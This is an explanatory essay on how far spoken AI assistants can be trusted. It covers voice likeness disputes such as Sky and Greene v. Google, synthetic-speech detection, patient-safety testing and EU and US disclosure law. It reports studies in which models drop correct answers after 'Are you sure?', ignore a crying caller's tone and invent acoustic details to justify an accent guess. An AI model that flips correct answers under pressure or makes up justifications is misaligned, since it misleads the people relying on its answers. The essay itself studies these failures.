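Across five models and four sets of spoken questions, the models changed 15% of their correct answers after a typed "Are you sure?" and 37% after a spoken one. Someone who checks a smart speaker's answer by asking it again could therefore get a false answer after a true one.

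All the questions were multiple choice, and the models are now old. Yao and colleagues found that training on 5,000 examples made models harder to mislead, so companies may already have reduced the problem in current products.

### Words without the tone of voice

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether four speech-to-speech systems hear that a speaker is confused or frightened and respond to it, as a person can. The systems were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni.

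In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insisted through tears that nothing was wrong. In another, it played a bank officer, and a frightened caller authorised a transfer of $8,400. In the third, a caller sarcastically agreed to volunteer at a food drive. Each scenario also had a version with the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. The systems followed the words rather than the tone in 119 of 120 runs. All four systems ended the call with the crying caller every time.

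Three of the four systems could usually tell whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic when the researchers asked them directly. When explicitly told not to rely on the words alone, they stopped most of the transfers where the caller sounded frightened, but they kept only one of 20 calls with the crying caller open.

The callers' voices were synthetic and each condition had only five runs, although the results were so uniform that more runs would probably not change them much. The scenarios tested decisions rather than factual answers. Someone who repeats an instruction about a medicine in a puzzled voice might likewise get a cheerful "That's right" instead of an explanation, but Bartelds and colleagues didn't test this.

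They did find another kind of false answer. When they played English passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands in other accents and asked which accent it was, three of the four systems mostly named the accent of the country in the passage. An Australian voice reading about Italy was identified as Italian, and GPT Realtime 2 justified this answer by describing sounds that were not in the recording.

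## The Sky dispute: assistants that sound like famous people

People have opinions about some voices before an assistant uses them. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a sound-alike of her voice. A sound-alike resembles a known person's voice but isn't a recording of it. OpenAI denied imitating her. The two sides agree on most of the events and disagree mainly about whether anyone intended the resemblance.

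### From the casting call to the withdrawal

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's version. Its casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 auditions in under a week. They presented their favourites to OpenAI, which chose five, including the actor who became the voice of Sky, and recorded them in San Francisco that June and July.

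On 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. In the 2013 film *Her*, she had played an AI that a man falls in love with. In the statement quoted by Good Morning America, Johansson says Altman thought her voice would be comforting and help people feel at ease with AI. She declined for personal reasons. OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, on 25 September.

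Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024, according to OpenAI's timeline, and asked if she would reconsider. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o three days later (two, by Johansson's account), before she and Altman had talked. Around the time of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her".

Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at a voice that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell from her own. According to Fortune (2024), she took Altman's post as a hint that the similarity was intentional. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters, and OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May. Altman replied the next day that Sky's voice "was never intended to resemble hers" and that OpenAI had cast the actor before approaching Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI says it paused the voice out of respect for Johansson, but she attributes the decision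 to her lawyers' involvement.

If OpenAI's dates are right, it didn't hire Sky's actor to replace Johansson after she refused. But it could already have wanted someone who sounded like her. Altman's two approaches to Johansson and his post suggest that the link to the film appealed to him, though they don't show that the casting directors knew or cared about it. OpenAI has not named the actor, to protect her privacy, and says she used her natural speaking voice.

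Researchers at Arizona State University used software to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses for the broadcaster NPR. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was.

The dispute seems never to have reached a court. OpenAI added five new voices that September and did not bring Sky back.

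### Bette Midler, Tom Waits and the law on imitation

American courts dealt with sound-alikes long before AI. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to perform a Midler song. The agency had permission to use the song and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible.

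Midler sued, and in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled in *Midler v. Ford* that she had a case under California law. The court's rule applies when someone deliberately imitates a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Copyright law did not block her claim because it protects recordings and songs, and the court called a voice "more personal than any work of authorship".

Johansson would have had more trouble proving that any imitation was deliberate. Midler could show that a singer had been told to copy her and had changed her own delivery to do it. An actor who speaks as she always speaks isn't imitating anyone, and she also has an interest in being able to sell her own voice. A court would have had to decide whether choosing an actor because she sounds like a star counts as imitation, and whether OpenAI had chosen its actor for that reason.

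*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) extended the protection. Tom Waits, a singer known for his rough voice, refused on principle to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired a musician to imitate him in a radio advertisement for corn chips. The jury's award included $2 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld most of the verdict. The court also accepted that the advertisement could break federal trademark law, because listeners might wrongly think that Waits endorsed the chips. The trademark claim therefore depended on whether listeners might be misled, though only about who endorsed the product, and Waits was the one who could sue.

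### Newer laws for cloned voices

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers a person's actual or simulated voice if people can readily identify whose it is. It protects everyone, not only celebrities, and can also apply to companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies.

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, explains that it would give everyone control over digital replicas of their voice or appearance and make producers and distributors of unauthorised replicas liable. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. The full Senate doesn't seem to have voted on it since, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before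 the new Congress meets in January.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors with less famous voices, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs. The actors had taken jobs through the freelance website Fiverr in 2019 and 2020 from customers who turned out to be Lovo employees. They say Lovo used the recordings to make and sell copies of their voices. A federal judge let them continue with their claims for breach of contract and for use of their voices without permission, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims (Loeb & Loeb, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, 2025). Their consumer protection claims also survived (Tushnet, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, 2025).

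The actors may never collect anything. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and the judge paused the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The company estimated its assets at $245,224, which is roughly the most that all its creditors together could get. It estimated its liabilities at $17,788, which presumably leaves out whatever it might owe the actors.

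Larger companies face similar suits. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that in August Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

The closest current parallel to the Sky dispute concerns NotebookLM, the Google product that turns documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. David Greene, who presented *Morning Edition* on American public radio for nearly a decade, sued Google in January 2026, saying that the male host has his voice, down to the cadence and mannerisms. Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026) reports that Google calls the suit "baseless" and says the voice belongs to a professional actor it paid.

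In *Greene v. Google*, Greene's lawyers, Mao and Stein (2026), rely partly on a test by an unnamed forensic software company. On a scale from −100% to 100%, the company gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had trained the voice on Greene. It treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two recordings come from the same speaker. The company found little or no similarity between the synthetic host and other public radio presenters, so a general public radio style doesn't explain the score.

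A similarity score like this can't show which recordings went into the software, because a paid actor who happened to sound like Greene could also score highly. Such coincidences may be common, since there are many well-known voices for a new one to resemble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 300 famous broadcasters and each has a 1 in 200 chance of sounding this much like a particular actor. The chance that the actor resembles at least one of them is then about 78%. A court therefore needs evidence of how a company chose or made a voice. Records of the actor's recording sessions, if Google has them, would be more informative than another similarity test.

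Mao and Stein try to avoid the problem by claiming both that Google trained on Greene's recordings and that it deliberately made the host sound like him, whatever method it used. The second claim can stand even if the first fails.

Google first tried to have the case treated as a matter of copyright, which would have seriously hurt Greene's case because copyright law allows people to imitate a recording, even very exactly. The judge rejected the argument in July and sent the case back to a state court (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He reasoned that Greene's complaint concerned the voice NotebookLM produced, not the recordings that may have gone into it. Google had also argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the imitating, but the judge answered that *Midler* was about imitating voices in general.

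A California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). A demurrer argues that a claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. Greene's case can therefore go ahead, but he has not yet had to prove that Google copied his voice.

### Famous voices for hire

Other companies have paid to use famous voices. Amazon began selling Samuel L. Jackson's voice for Alexa in 2019, at first for 99 cents, and buyers could choose whether it swore. It later added Melissa McCarthy and Shaquille O'Neal, then stopped offering celebrity voices in 2023. Meta gave its assistant the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and other actors in 2024. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has agreements to use the voices of Michael Caine and, through their estates, dead stars such as Judy Garland and Laurence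 Olivier. The Garland and Olivier voices read aloud articles and books that users supply.

Speechify is an app that reads text aloud in the licensed voices of Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and others. Mao and Stein quote its founder, Cliff Weitzman, who said that "people feel so close to the voice", to show that Google took something valuable from Greene. Listeners might feel the same closeness when a voice gives them a false answer.

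The licence matters a great deal to the actor, who agrees to the use and gets paid, but much less to someone listening to Judi Dench's voice explain the symptoms of appendicitis. A licensed copy should sound at least as much like her as an unlicensed one, and she hasn't checked the answers in either case.

### Does a familiar voice make a claim more believable?

In *Familiar voices are more intelligible, even if they are not recognized as familiar* (2018), Holmes, Domingo and Johnsrude recruited pairs of people who had known each other for at least six months. When someone else was talking at the same time, participants understood their partner's speech better than a stranger's, even when the researchers had altered the partner's voice so much that participants no longer recognised it. People tend to treat ease of understanding as a sign of truth, so a familiar voice could gain some credibility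 even when listeners don't recognise it.

That argument combines two findings that researchers obtained separately. The first depends on competing speech, so a familiar voice may have no such advantage in a quiet kitchen. The participants also knew each other personally, which is different from having seen someone in films. A familiar voice might also help people notice a contradiction, because they take in more of the words.

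Admiration for a celebrity might also make an answer more believable, though most of the evidence on admiration comes from advertising. *The effectiveness of celebrity endorsements* (Knoll and Matthes, 2017) combined 46 studies with 10,357 participants and found that the effect varied greatly with the celebrity and the product. Attitudes towards a product improved by 0.90 standard deviations when a male actor who suited it endorsed it implicitly, and fell by 0.96 when a female model who didn't suit it endorsed it openly. For comparison, the German smart speaker experiments found that hearing an answer instead of reading it raised its credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

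These are the extremes, so they don't tell us much about the effect of an average celebrity. They suggest that a famous voice helps only when people see a connection between the celebrity and the subject. An actor known for playing doctors might make an answer about medicine more believable, while Samuel L. Jackson's voice might make it less so. Knoll and Matthes also found that celebrities did worse than quality seals and awards. Naming a good source might therefore make a correct answer more believable than hiring a star would.

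Most of those endorsements involved pictures, names or written text. In *Implicit Assimilation and Explicit Contrast*, Forehand and Perkins (2005) studied celebrity voice-overs in commercials. When they measured attitudes indirectly, people's feelings about the celebrity carried over to the brand. People who recognised the voice could correct for its influence when asked their opinion of the brand, and some corrected too far.

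If this applies to assistants, a voice that vaguely reminds people of someone they like could influence them more than a voice labelled with a famous name. Labelling Judi Dench's voice as hers would let listeners discount it. Nobody could label Sky this way, since OpenAI says the voice was not meant to sound like anyone famous.

But liking a brand is different from believing a statement. No published experiment seems to have had an assistant give the same true and false answers in both a celebrity's voice and an unknown one, so it isn't known whether a famous voice affects how much people believe factual answers, how well they tell true answers from false ones, or how often they check them.

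The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could license one well-known voice and choose an unknown voice that people find equally clear and pleasant. One group would hear the unknown voice, another would hear the celebrity's without being told whose it was, and a third would hear the celebrity's voice and see the name. The researchers would ask participants beforehand how much they liked several celebrities, to see whether admiration made the difference, and afterwards whether they recognised the voice, to test whether recognition lets people correct for the voice's influence. To detect an effect as small as the one in the German study, they would need about 250 people in each group, and considerably more to compare people who recognised the voice with people who didn't.

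OpenAI's casting criteria make the missing evidence more important. The company wanted a warm, charismatic and "approachable voice that inspires trust", and Altman had similar hopes for Johansson. It is natural to want a pleasant voice. But an actor records the voice before anyone knows what people will ask, so any trust it inspires applies to wrong answers as much as to right ones.

### Noticing a synthetic voice

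A famous voice could do more damage in a clip that people take for a recording of the real person. Whether they would notice that the clip is fake depends partly on how well they can hear that speech is synthetic. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, 47 listeners could play each of 20 clips as often as they liked and mark any part that sounded artificial. They correctly left 96.4% of the genuine speech unmarked, but marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips.

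The 8.3% score shows that listeners missed most of the synthetic speech, but it probably makes them look less suspicious than they were. The researchers divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and scored every window. Listeners could mark a whole stretch or flag a single moment, and a flag counted for only about half a second. Since every clip lasted more than ten seconds, a listener who was sure that a whole clip was fake but placed only one flag would have scored about 5%. The score therefore doesn't mean that listeners took the synthetic clips for genuine 92% of the time.

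The researchers also combined all the listeners' marks to classify each clip. All five fully synthetic clips came out as only partly synthetic, so people seem to have noticed something wrong without realising how much of the clip it affected.

On the other hand, the participants were looking for fakes, which people listening to a podcast usually aren't. They also didn't know the speakers. Listeners who know a celebrity well might notice a wrong mannerism, or they might recognise the voice and stop looking for signs of a fake, and we can't tell which from this study.

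### The "verified source" label

In the same study, a randomly chosen half of the clips, synthetic and genuine alike, carried a note saying that the recording came from a verified source. Only a quarter of the clips were entirely genuine, so anyone who took the note as proof that a clip was genuine would have been wrong roughly three-quarters of the time.

The label had no significant effect on how much synthetic speech listeners caught. They caught about 3 percentage points less when it was present, which could easily be chance. But the study was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points less to 1 point more. Since listeners caught only 19% of the synthetic speech overall, a loss of 7 points would be substantial, so the result is not good evidence that such labels are harmless.

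The label may have made people less careful. They spent an average of 32 seconds less on clips that carried it, although they also changed their marks slightly more often. The researchers don't report whether either difference was statistically significant. People who spend less time on a clip because of a label might also spend less time on a spoken answer and look up fewer of its claims.

Even an honest "verified source" label may mean only that a recording came from Michael Caine's licensed voice, and what the voice says can still be false. A listener could easily think the label means that somebody checked the facts. A label such as "licensed voice, unchecked answer" would be clearer, though a company seems unlikely to choose it. Telling people that the speaker is an AI doesn't solve this problem either.

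### A false fact in a lawful voice

Suppose an assistant tells someone to feed a wolf. Under the laws on voices, the accuracy of the advice makes no difference to who can complain:

| | The advice is true | The advice is false |
|---|---|---|
| The voice belongs to a paid actor or consenting star | Nobody has a claim | Nobody has a claim |
| The voice deliberately imitates a star without permission | The star may have a claim | The star may have a claim |

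The table doesn't include the person who followed the advice. That person might be able to sue under laws on dangerous products or misleading business practices, but those laws would apply equally to advice on a screen. Some voice cases do include consumer protection claims. Greene, for example, accuses Google of not disclosing that it had designed the host to imitate him. The alleged deception is about whose voice it is, so Google could end it by changing the voice without changing what the host says.

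These laws protect people from having their identity used without permission, and expecting them to do more would be unreasonable. A rule that punished false statements more heavily when they are spoken in a pleasant voice would be almost impossible to apply. But a company could follow all of these laws, pay its actors generously and still sell an assistant that sounds more trustworthy than it is.

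Celebrities who license their voices may have some influence over how assistants use them. They take a risk with every answer, so they could ask for limits on the topics the voice covers. Amazon's Samuel L. Jackson voice didn't handle shopping, lists or reminders, and Alexa's usual voice took over for those. The same arrangement could keep a famous voice away from questions about medicines. A celebrity could also ask for the right to withdraw the voice if the assistant made too many mistakes.

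## A safety test for voice AI in health care, and the standards speech calls for

In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes a framework for testing whether a voice AI system is safe enough to talk to patients. Hussein calls it an "untested conceptual proposal, not a validated standard", so nobody yet knows whether systems that pass would harm fewer patients, or whether a hospital could afford to run the test.

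### Six places where a call can go wrong

The test follows the whole path from what a patient says to what the patient does afterwards. Hussein divides it into six domains. The examples below are invented and concern a follow-up call after an operation.

| Domain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Recognising speech that matters clinically | The system misses the word for fever |
| Preserving the intended meaning | The patient says the wound is wet, and the system records that the patient washed it |
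| Local clinical grounding | The system recommends a medicine that local pharmacies don't stock |
| Recognising risk and passing the patient to a human | The system suspects an infection and transfers the call to an office that has closed |
| Understanding by ear and being able to act | The patient hears five instructions and remembers two |
| Governance, which cuts across the other five | The company updates the model and nobody repeats the test |

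The German experiments covered only part of this. They measured whether listeners believed an answer, but a patient can believe an instruction and still forget it or have no way to get to the clinic.

*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives some support for testing the whole path. It describes Polaris, a system that has handled more than 10 million real patient calls, and reports that many apparent reasoning errors start earlier, in steps such as speech recognition. The paper comes from Polaris's developer, which has an interest in how safe the system looks but no obvious interest in where its errors start.

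### A good average doesn't excuse a missed infection

Under Hussein's procedure, evaluators first specify what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The evaluators then collect evidence for each domain. A critical failure blocks the system however well it does elsewhere, a rule Hussein calls a non-compensatory safety gate. In Hussein's hypothetical case, a system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery does well on average but misses a red flag, a sign that a patient may need urgent care. That failure alone could keep the system out of use.

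Suppose a system scores 62 out of 100 for recognising risk and 98, 97, 95, 96 and 92 in the other five domains. Its average is 90, so a hospital that looked only at the average would pass the system and use it for phone calls.

Failures do seem to cluster in this way. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* compared three models' written answers to questions about recovery from a spinal operation. The safety screening flagged only two questions, one about showering and one about wound discharge. Each category had only four to ten questions, so this is weak evidence that wound care is especially dangerous. But it shows how a good overall score can hide a specific problem. *Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* describes a pilot in which a postoperative chatbot did not adequately label three of ten possibly urgent problems, including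 symptoms that suggested a blood clot in a deep vein. With only ten cases, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

Hussein doesn't set universal numerical thresholds, which is reasonable because a reminder service and a system that assesses wounds carry different risks. But this gives a lot of influence to whoever decides the length of the test. If one miss means failure, a system that misses one red flag in 1,000 would pass a test of 100 red flags about 90% of the time, but a test of 3,000 only 5% of the time. Developers would therefore have a reason to prefer the shorter test.

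A safety test for missed red flags also needs to limit false alarms. Otherwise a system could pass by sending every patient to hospital. Hussein requires that escalation to a human be "feasible", and a clinic with two nurses can't take a thousand escalated calls a day.

Other proposals differ mainly in how they decide what evidence to require. McCaffrey, Frost and colleagues convened a taskforce that worked through five uses of AI agents in health care and grouped the risks by agent, data, patient and clinician. Expert agreement makes a framework easier to adopt but doesn't show that it works. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* recommends randomised trials for systems that suggest treatments, and lighter studies for administrative work and general health education. But much of what people ask a smart speaker sounds like general health education, and an answer that gets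 the symptoms of appendicitis wrong can still delay somebody's trip to hospital.

### How many false beliefs survive

Gates suit errors that could injure somebody. For everyday questions, about opening times or the number of bones in the body, it makes more sense to estimate how often people end up with a false belief that they never correct:

uncorrected false beliefs = error rate × share who believe the false answer × share of those who don't check it

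These figures are invented:

| | Error rate | Believe the false answer | Don't check | Uncorrected false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5% | 60% | 80% | 2.40% |
| Speech, checking unchanged | 5% | 66% | 80% | 2.64% |
| Speech, checking halved | 5% | 66% | 90% | 2.97% |

If speech cuts the share of people who check from 20% to 10%, the speaking assistant's error rate can be no higher than 2.4% ÷ (0.66 × 0.90) = 4.0% for it to do as well as text. If the share stays at 20%, the limit is about 4.5%.

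Belief has been measured better than checking. An effect as large as the one in the German study would raise the share of believers from 60% to about 69%, slightly more than the table assumes. If checking stayed the same, the error rate would then have to fall to 4.3%, or to 3.9% if the true effect were twice as large.

Checking could matter much more, depending on how many people check written answers in the first place. Anderl and colleagues found that 7% of their participants admitted looking something up, while nearly 60% of Google's said they would. The next table keeps the 5% error rate for text and the rise in belief from 60% to 66%, and gives the error rate that speech would need to match text:

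| Share who check a written answer | Speech leaves checking unchanged | Speech halves checking | Speech stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Speech can't do much more damage by discouraging checking if hardly anyone checks text answers. But if most people do, a speaking assistant might need an error rate little more than a third of a text assistant's. How often people actually check is the most important unknown here, because nobody has measured it well enough to say which row or column is right.

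The formula also assumes that a check always corrects the mistake. If checks worked only half the time, the required rate in the 20% row with checking halved would rise from 4.0% to 4.3%. The formula also gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong dose, so it can't replace Hussein's gates.

The calculations so far assume the same error rate for written and spoken answers, which may be too low for speech. If the voice version of a product got 8% of answers wrong, the bottom row of the first table would rise from 2.97% to 4.75%, about twice the figure for text.

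### Testing the product people hear

A speaking assistant should therefore first have to pass a test of the voice product itself. There is now fairly direct evidence that producing speech can make a model less accurate. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that two open models, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, were substantially less accurate when they answered spoken questions in text and speech together than when they answered the same questions in text alone. The researchers scored the text that the models generated alongside the sound, so unclear audio can't explain the difference. These models alternate between pieces of text and pieces of speech, so a system that finishes a written answer before reading it out shouldn't have this particular problem.

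A model's spoken words can also differ from its text. In *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o's audio model scored 91.4 for consistency between the two, compared with 96.9 for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. Open models with more natural speech tended to follow the intended text less closely. A company that tests only the text could miss these errors.

The gap between text and speech scores varies too much for testers to run a cheaper text-only test and subtract a few points. Ray and colleagues found that unfamiliar accents reduced the performance of xAI's voice agent on customer service tasks by 38% but hardly affected Google's. The gap can even reverse. On one set of reasoning questions in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with a recording than with text alone, partly because the recording contained useful cues that the text left out.

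The main difficulty is the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 4% one, a tester would need about 6,700 questions in each format, and more to compare accents or noise levels. One clinician in *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* wanted tools validated with women's voices as well as men's, and with old and young speakers. That is a fair request, but meeting it multiplies the amount of testing.

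Companies can also object that test results go out of date. OpenAI, for example, replaced the model behind ChatGPT Voice in July and updated it in October. A full test after every update would be excessive, but a company could run a smaller one and repeat the full test if the results had changed. The testing requirement has the best evidence behind it of all the candidates.

### Naming sources and voicing doubt

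Naming the source aloud takes only a second or two per answer. The German experiments suggest it should be compulsory, because listeners marked an answer down when its source was poor but not when it gave no source.

An assistant reading out a search extract can name the website it came from. A language model may combine several sources or use none, and naming a respectable source can then make an unsupported sentence more believable. The older Alexa attributed false claims to the fact checkers who had debunked them. So a rule on naming sources should also require that the source supports the sentence. This is much harder to test than whether the assistant named a source.

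Voicing uncertainty might help listeners choose which answers to check, though nobody has shown that it makes them more careful about false statements. It also makes answers longer and could make a product sound worse than a competitor's. The main objection is that it helps only if the answers voiced with more uncertainty are the ones more likely to be wrong.

For that reason, a regulator shouldn't require a particular number of hedges. It could ask a company to show that answers in a doubtful voice or with doubtful wording are wrong more often than confident ones. A company that can't show this would do better to leave the hedges out.

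### Transcripts and a spoken "check that"

A transcript with links would let listeners reread an answer and open another source. ChatGPT and Alexa+ already save conversations, so adding links should be fairly easy.

The kind of help the link leads to matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI system had correctly extracted details from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%, but the false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success. Participants got either the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model.

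People given the three paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as those given the whole article, and worked faster. People given the AI explanation also worked faster but missed more errors. A good transcript would therefore show the passage that supports each claim rather than a second AI summary, which could lead people to miss more errors. For complicated answers, it would also link to the full source.

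Most people will probably never open the transcript, and a cook who has already used the wrong temperature gains little from reading it afterward. The transcript also leaves a written record of private questions, which matters on a shared family account. These drawbacks are reasons to let people turn transcripts off, but they are a weak argument against offering them.

Saying "check that" would be quicker, and listeners could do it while driving. When Liao and Sundar offered a verification button in a typed chatbot, nearly half of the participants used it. Nobody seems to have tested a spoken version, which would require the company to run another search and the listener to wait a few seconds.

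But if the assistant responds to "check that" by explaining why its answer was right, the explanation will be much like the AI explanations that Irons and colleagues found harmful. Their model was instructed to justify the answer whether or not it was correct. The command should instead start a new search, look for evidence against the answer and read out a sentence from a named source. Asking the model whether it is sure is not an adequate check, because the models that Yao and colleagues tested often dropped a correct answer when asked this.

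Even a good version of the check helps only people who already doubt the answer. For questions about medicines, the assistant could run the check before answering, though this would make the pause longer.

### Vetted sources and less humanlike voices

Another option is to let an assistant answer high-stakes questions only from sources that experts have approved. Alexa+, which uses licensed news, had a clean record in NewsGuard's audit, though the audit didn't show that the licences were the reason. But the lumbar fusion study suggests that approved sources are easiest to find for the questions models already answer best. All three models did best on subjects with standard guidance, such as when to restart blood thinners, and worse on recovery times that depend on the patient.

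They would also lead to more refusals. In an invented example, an assistant that answers 100 questions with a 5% error rate gives 95 right answers and five wrong ones. A stricter one that declines 20 of them and gets 4% of the rest wrong gives about 77 right answers and three wrong ones. It avoids about two errors but withholds about 18 correct answers. That could well be worth it for questions about doses, but not for opening times. It also matters who approves the sources, because advice that is sound in London may refer a patient in Mogadishu to a service that doesn't exist there. Hussein's domain of local clinical grounding should catch that kind of failure.

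Of the proposed standards, making the voice less humanlike has the weakest support. Typed chatbots also create social presence, the feeling of talking to somebody, so changing the voice wouldn't remove it. A flat voice could also be harder to follow, which would hurt the people who most depend on speech.

It should be possible to make a voice that is easy to understand but still recognisably artificial. Researchers could compare such a voice with a lifelike one, using the same true and false answers for both. Until someone does, requiring robotic voices would have a definite drawback, and any benefit would be speculative.

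### What the law requires of a speaking assistant

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the July amendments to the Act postponed other deadlines but not this one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this means for voice. They aren't binding, but they indicate how the Commission reads the law:

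- An assistant should say at the start that it is an AI. The Commission's example is "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone or a notice in the terms of use isn't enough.
- One clear notice usually suffices, but reminders are likely to be necessary for riskier uses such as health advice.
- The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks.
- A company can skip the notice if the AI is obvious. A robotic voice counts towards that, but the exception is narrow and doesn't cover products open to the public if children, older people or others may find it less obvious.

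Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks in synthetic audio. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Live speech that nobody records may be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the speech is AI-generated. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

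All of these rules concern where the voice comes from. An assistant that gets 1% of its answers wrong and one that gets 30% wrong both meet the duty to disclose if they introduce themselves as AI.

The European Commission says one purpose of the notice is to avoid overreliance, on the theory that people who know they are talking to an AI will adjust their trust. The notice is unlikely to be enough, since it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and the German listeners believed false answers more than readers did even though they thought they were hearing a smart speaker.

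The AI Act has accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the rules for major high-risk categories will apply in December 2027 and August 2028. A general assistant that answers a question about a nosebleed doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories. EU consumer law already bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, so a company that falsely advertised its assistant's accuracy could be breaking that law, but the same applies to typed chatbots.

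The United States doesn't seem to have a general federal equivalent of Article 50. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closest for medical calls. It covers clinics and other health providers that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. In an audio conversation, the provider must disclose the AI at the start and end, and tell the patient how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. It also doesn't cover somebody at home asking Alexa about a rash, because no health provider is involved.

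The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent. This protects people from unwanted calls, whether or not the caller tells the truth. The Food and Drug Administration can require evidence of safety and effectiveness for software that qualifies as a medical device. That depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general-purpose assistant may not qualify.

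### The case against a special standard for speech

Speech is the only practical way for some people to use an AI system. Without a spoken answer, a blind person with wet hands, an older person who can't manage a touchscreen or somebody who never learned to read may get no answer. These people lose the most if a stricter rule makes the assistant refuse more often.

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* reports on a UK focus group that discussed Dora, a service that telephones patients after eye surgery. The contributors saw a call in their own language as a chance to "speak in private", without a relative or interpreter. Their support for the service depended on trust and safety, and one usually hung up on machines that spoke English. Comparing a spoken answer only with the same answer on a screen leaves out the help these patients have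 now from relatives and interpreters.

The measured effects are also small. In the first table above, speech adds 24 uncorrected false beliefs for every 10,000 answers if the rate of checking stays the same. A better model could easily make a bigger difference than any rule about voices. If the rule applied only to speech, a company might keep the old error rate in text, where most of the same mistakes would still reach people.

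Products are also getting harder to classify as speech or text. ChatGPT Voice speaks its reply and displays it at the same time, and people can type a question and have the answer read aloud. A company could show captions on a speaker's small screen and claim that the device now follows the text standard, even if its owner is usually too far away to read them.

These are good arguments against setting a lower permitted error rate for all spoken answers, and nobody knows enough about checking to choose between 4.5% and 1.8%. The arguments are much weaker against testing the voice version separately, because people who depend on speech have the most to lose if that version is less accurate than the text version.

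A simpler rule would set the same limit on uncorrected false beliefs for every format and let companies decide how to meet it. A voice assistant could meet it with fewer errors, better sources or an easier way to check answers. The test would have to include people who use only speech, because an on-screen link doesn't help someone who can't see it. Medical systems would also have to pass gates like Hussein's in every format, because missing an infected wound is no less dangerous in writing than in speech.
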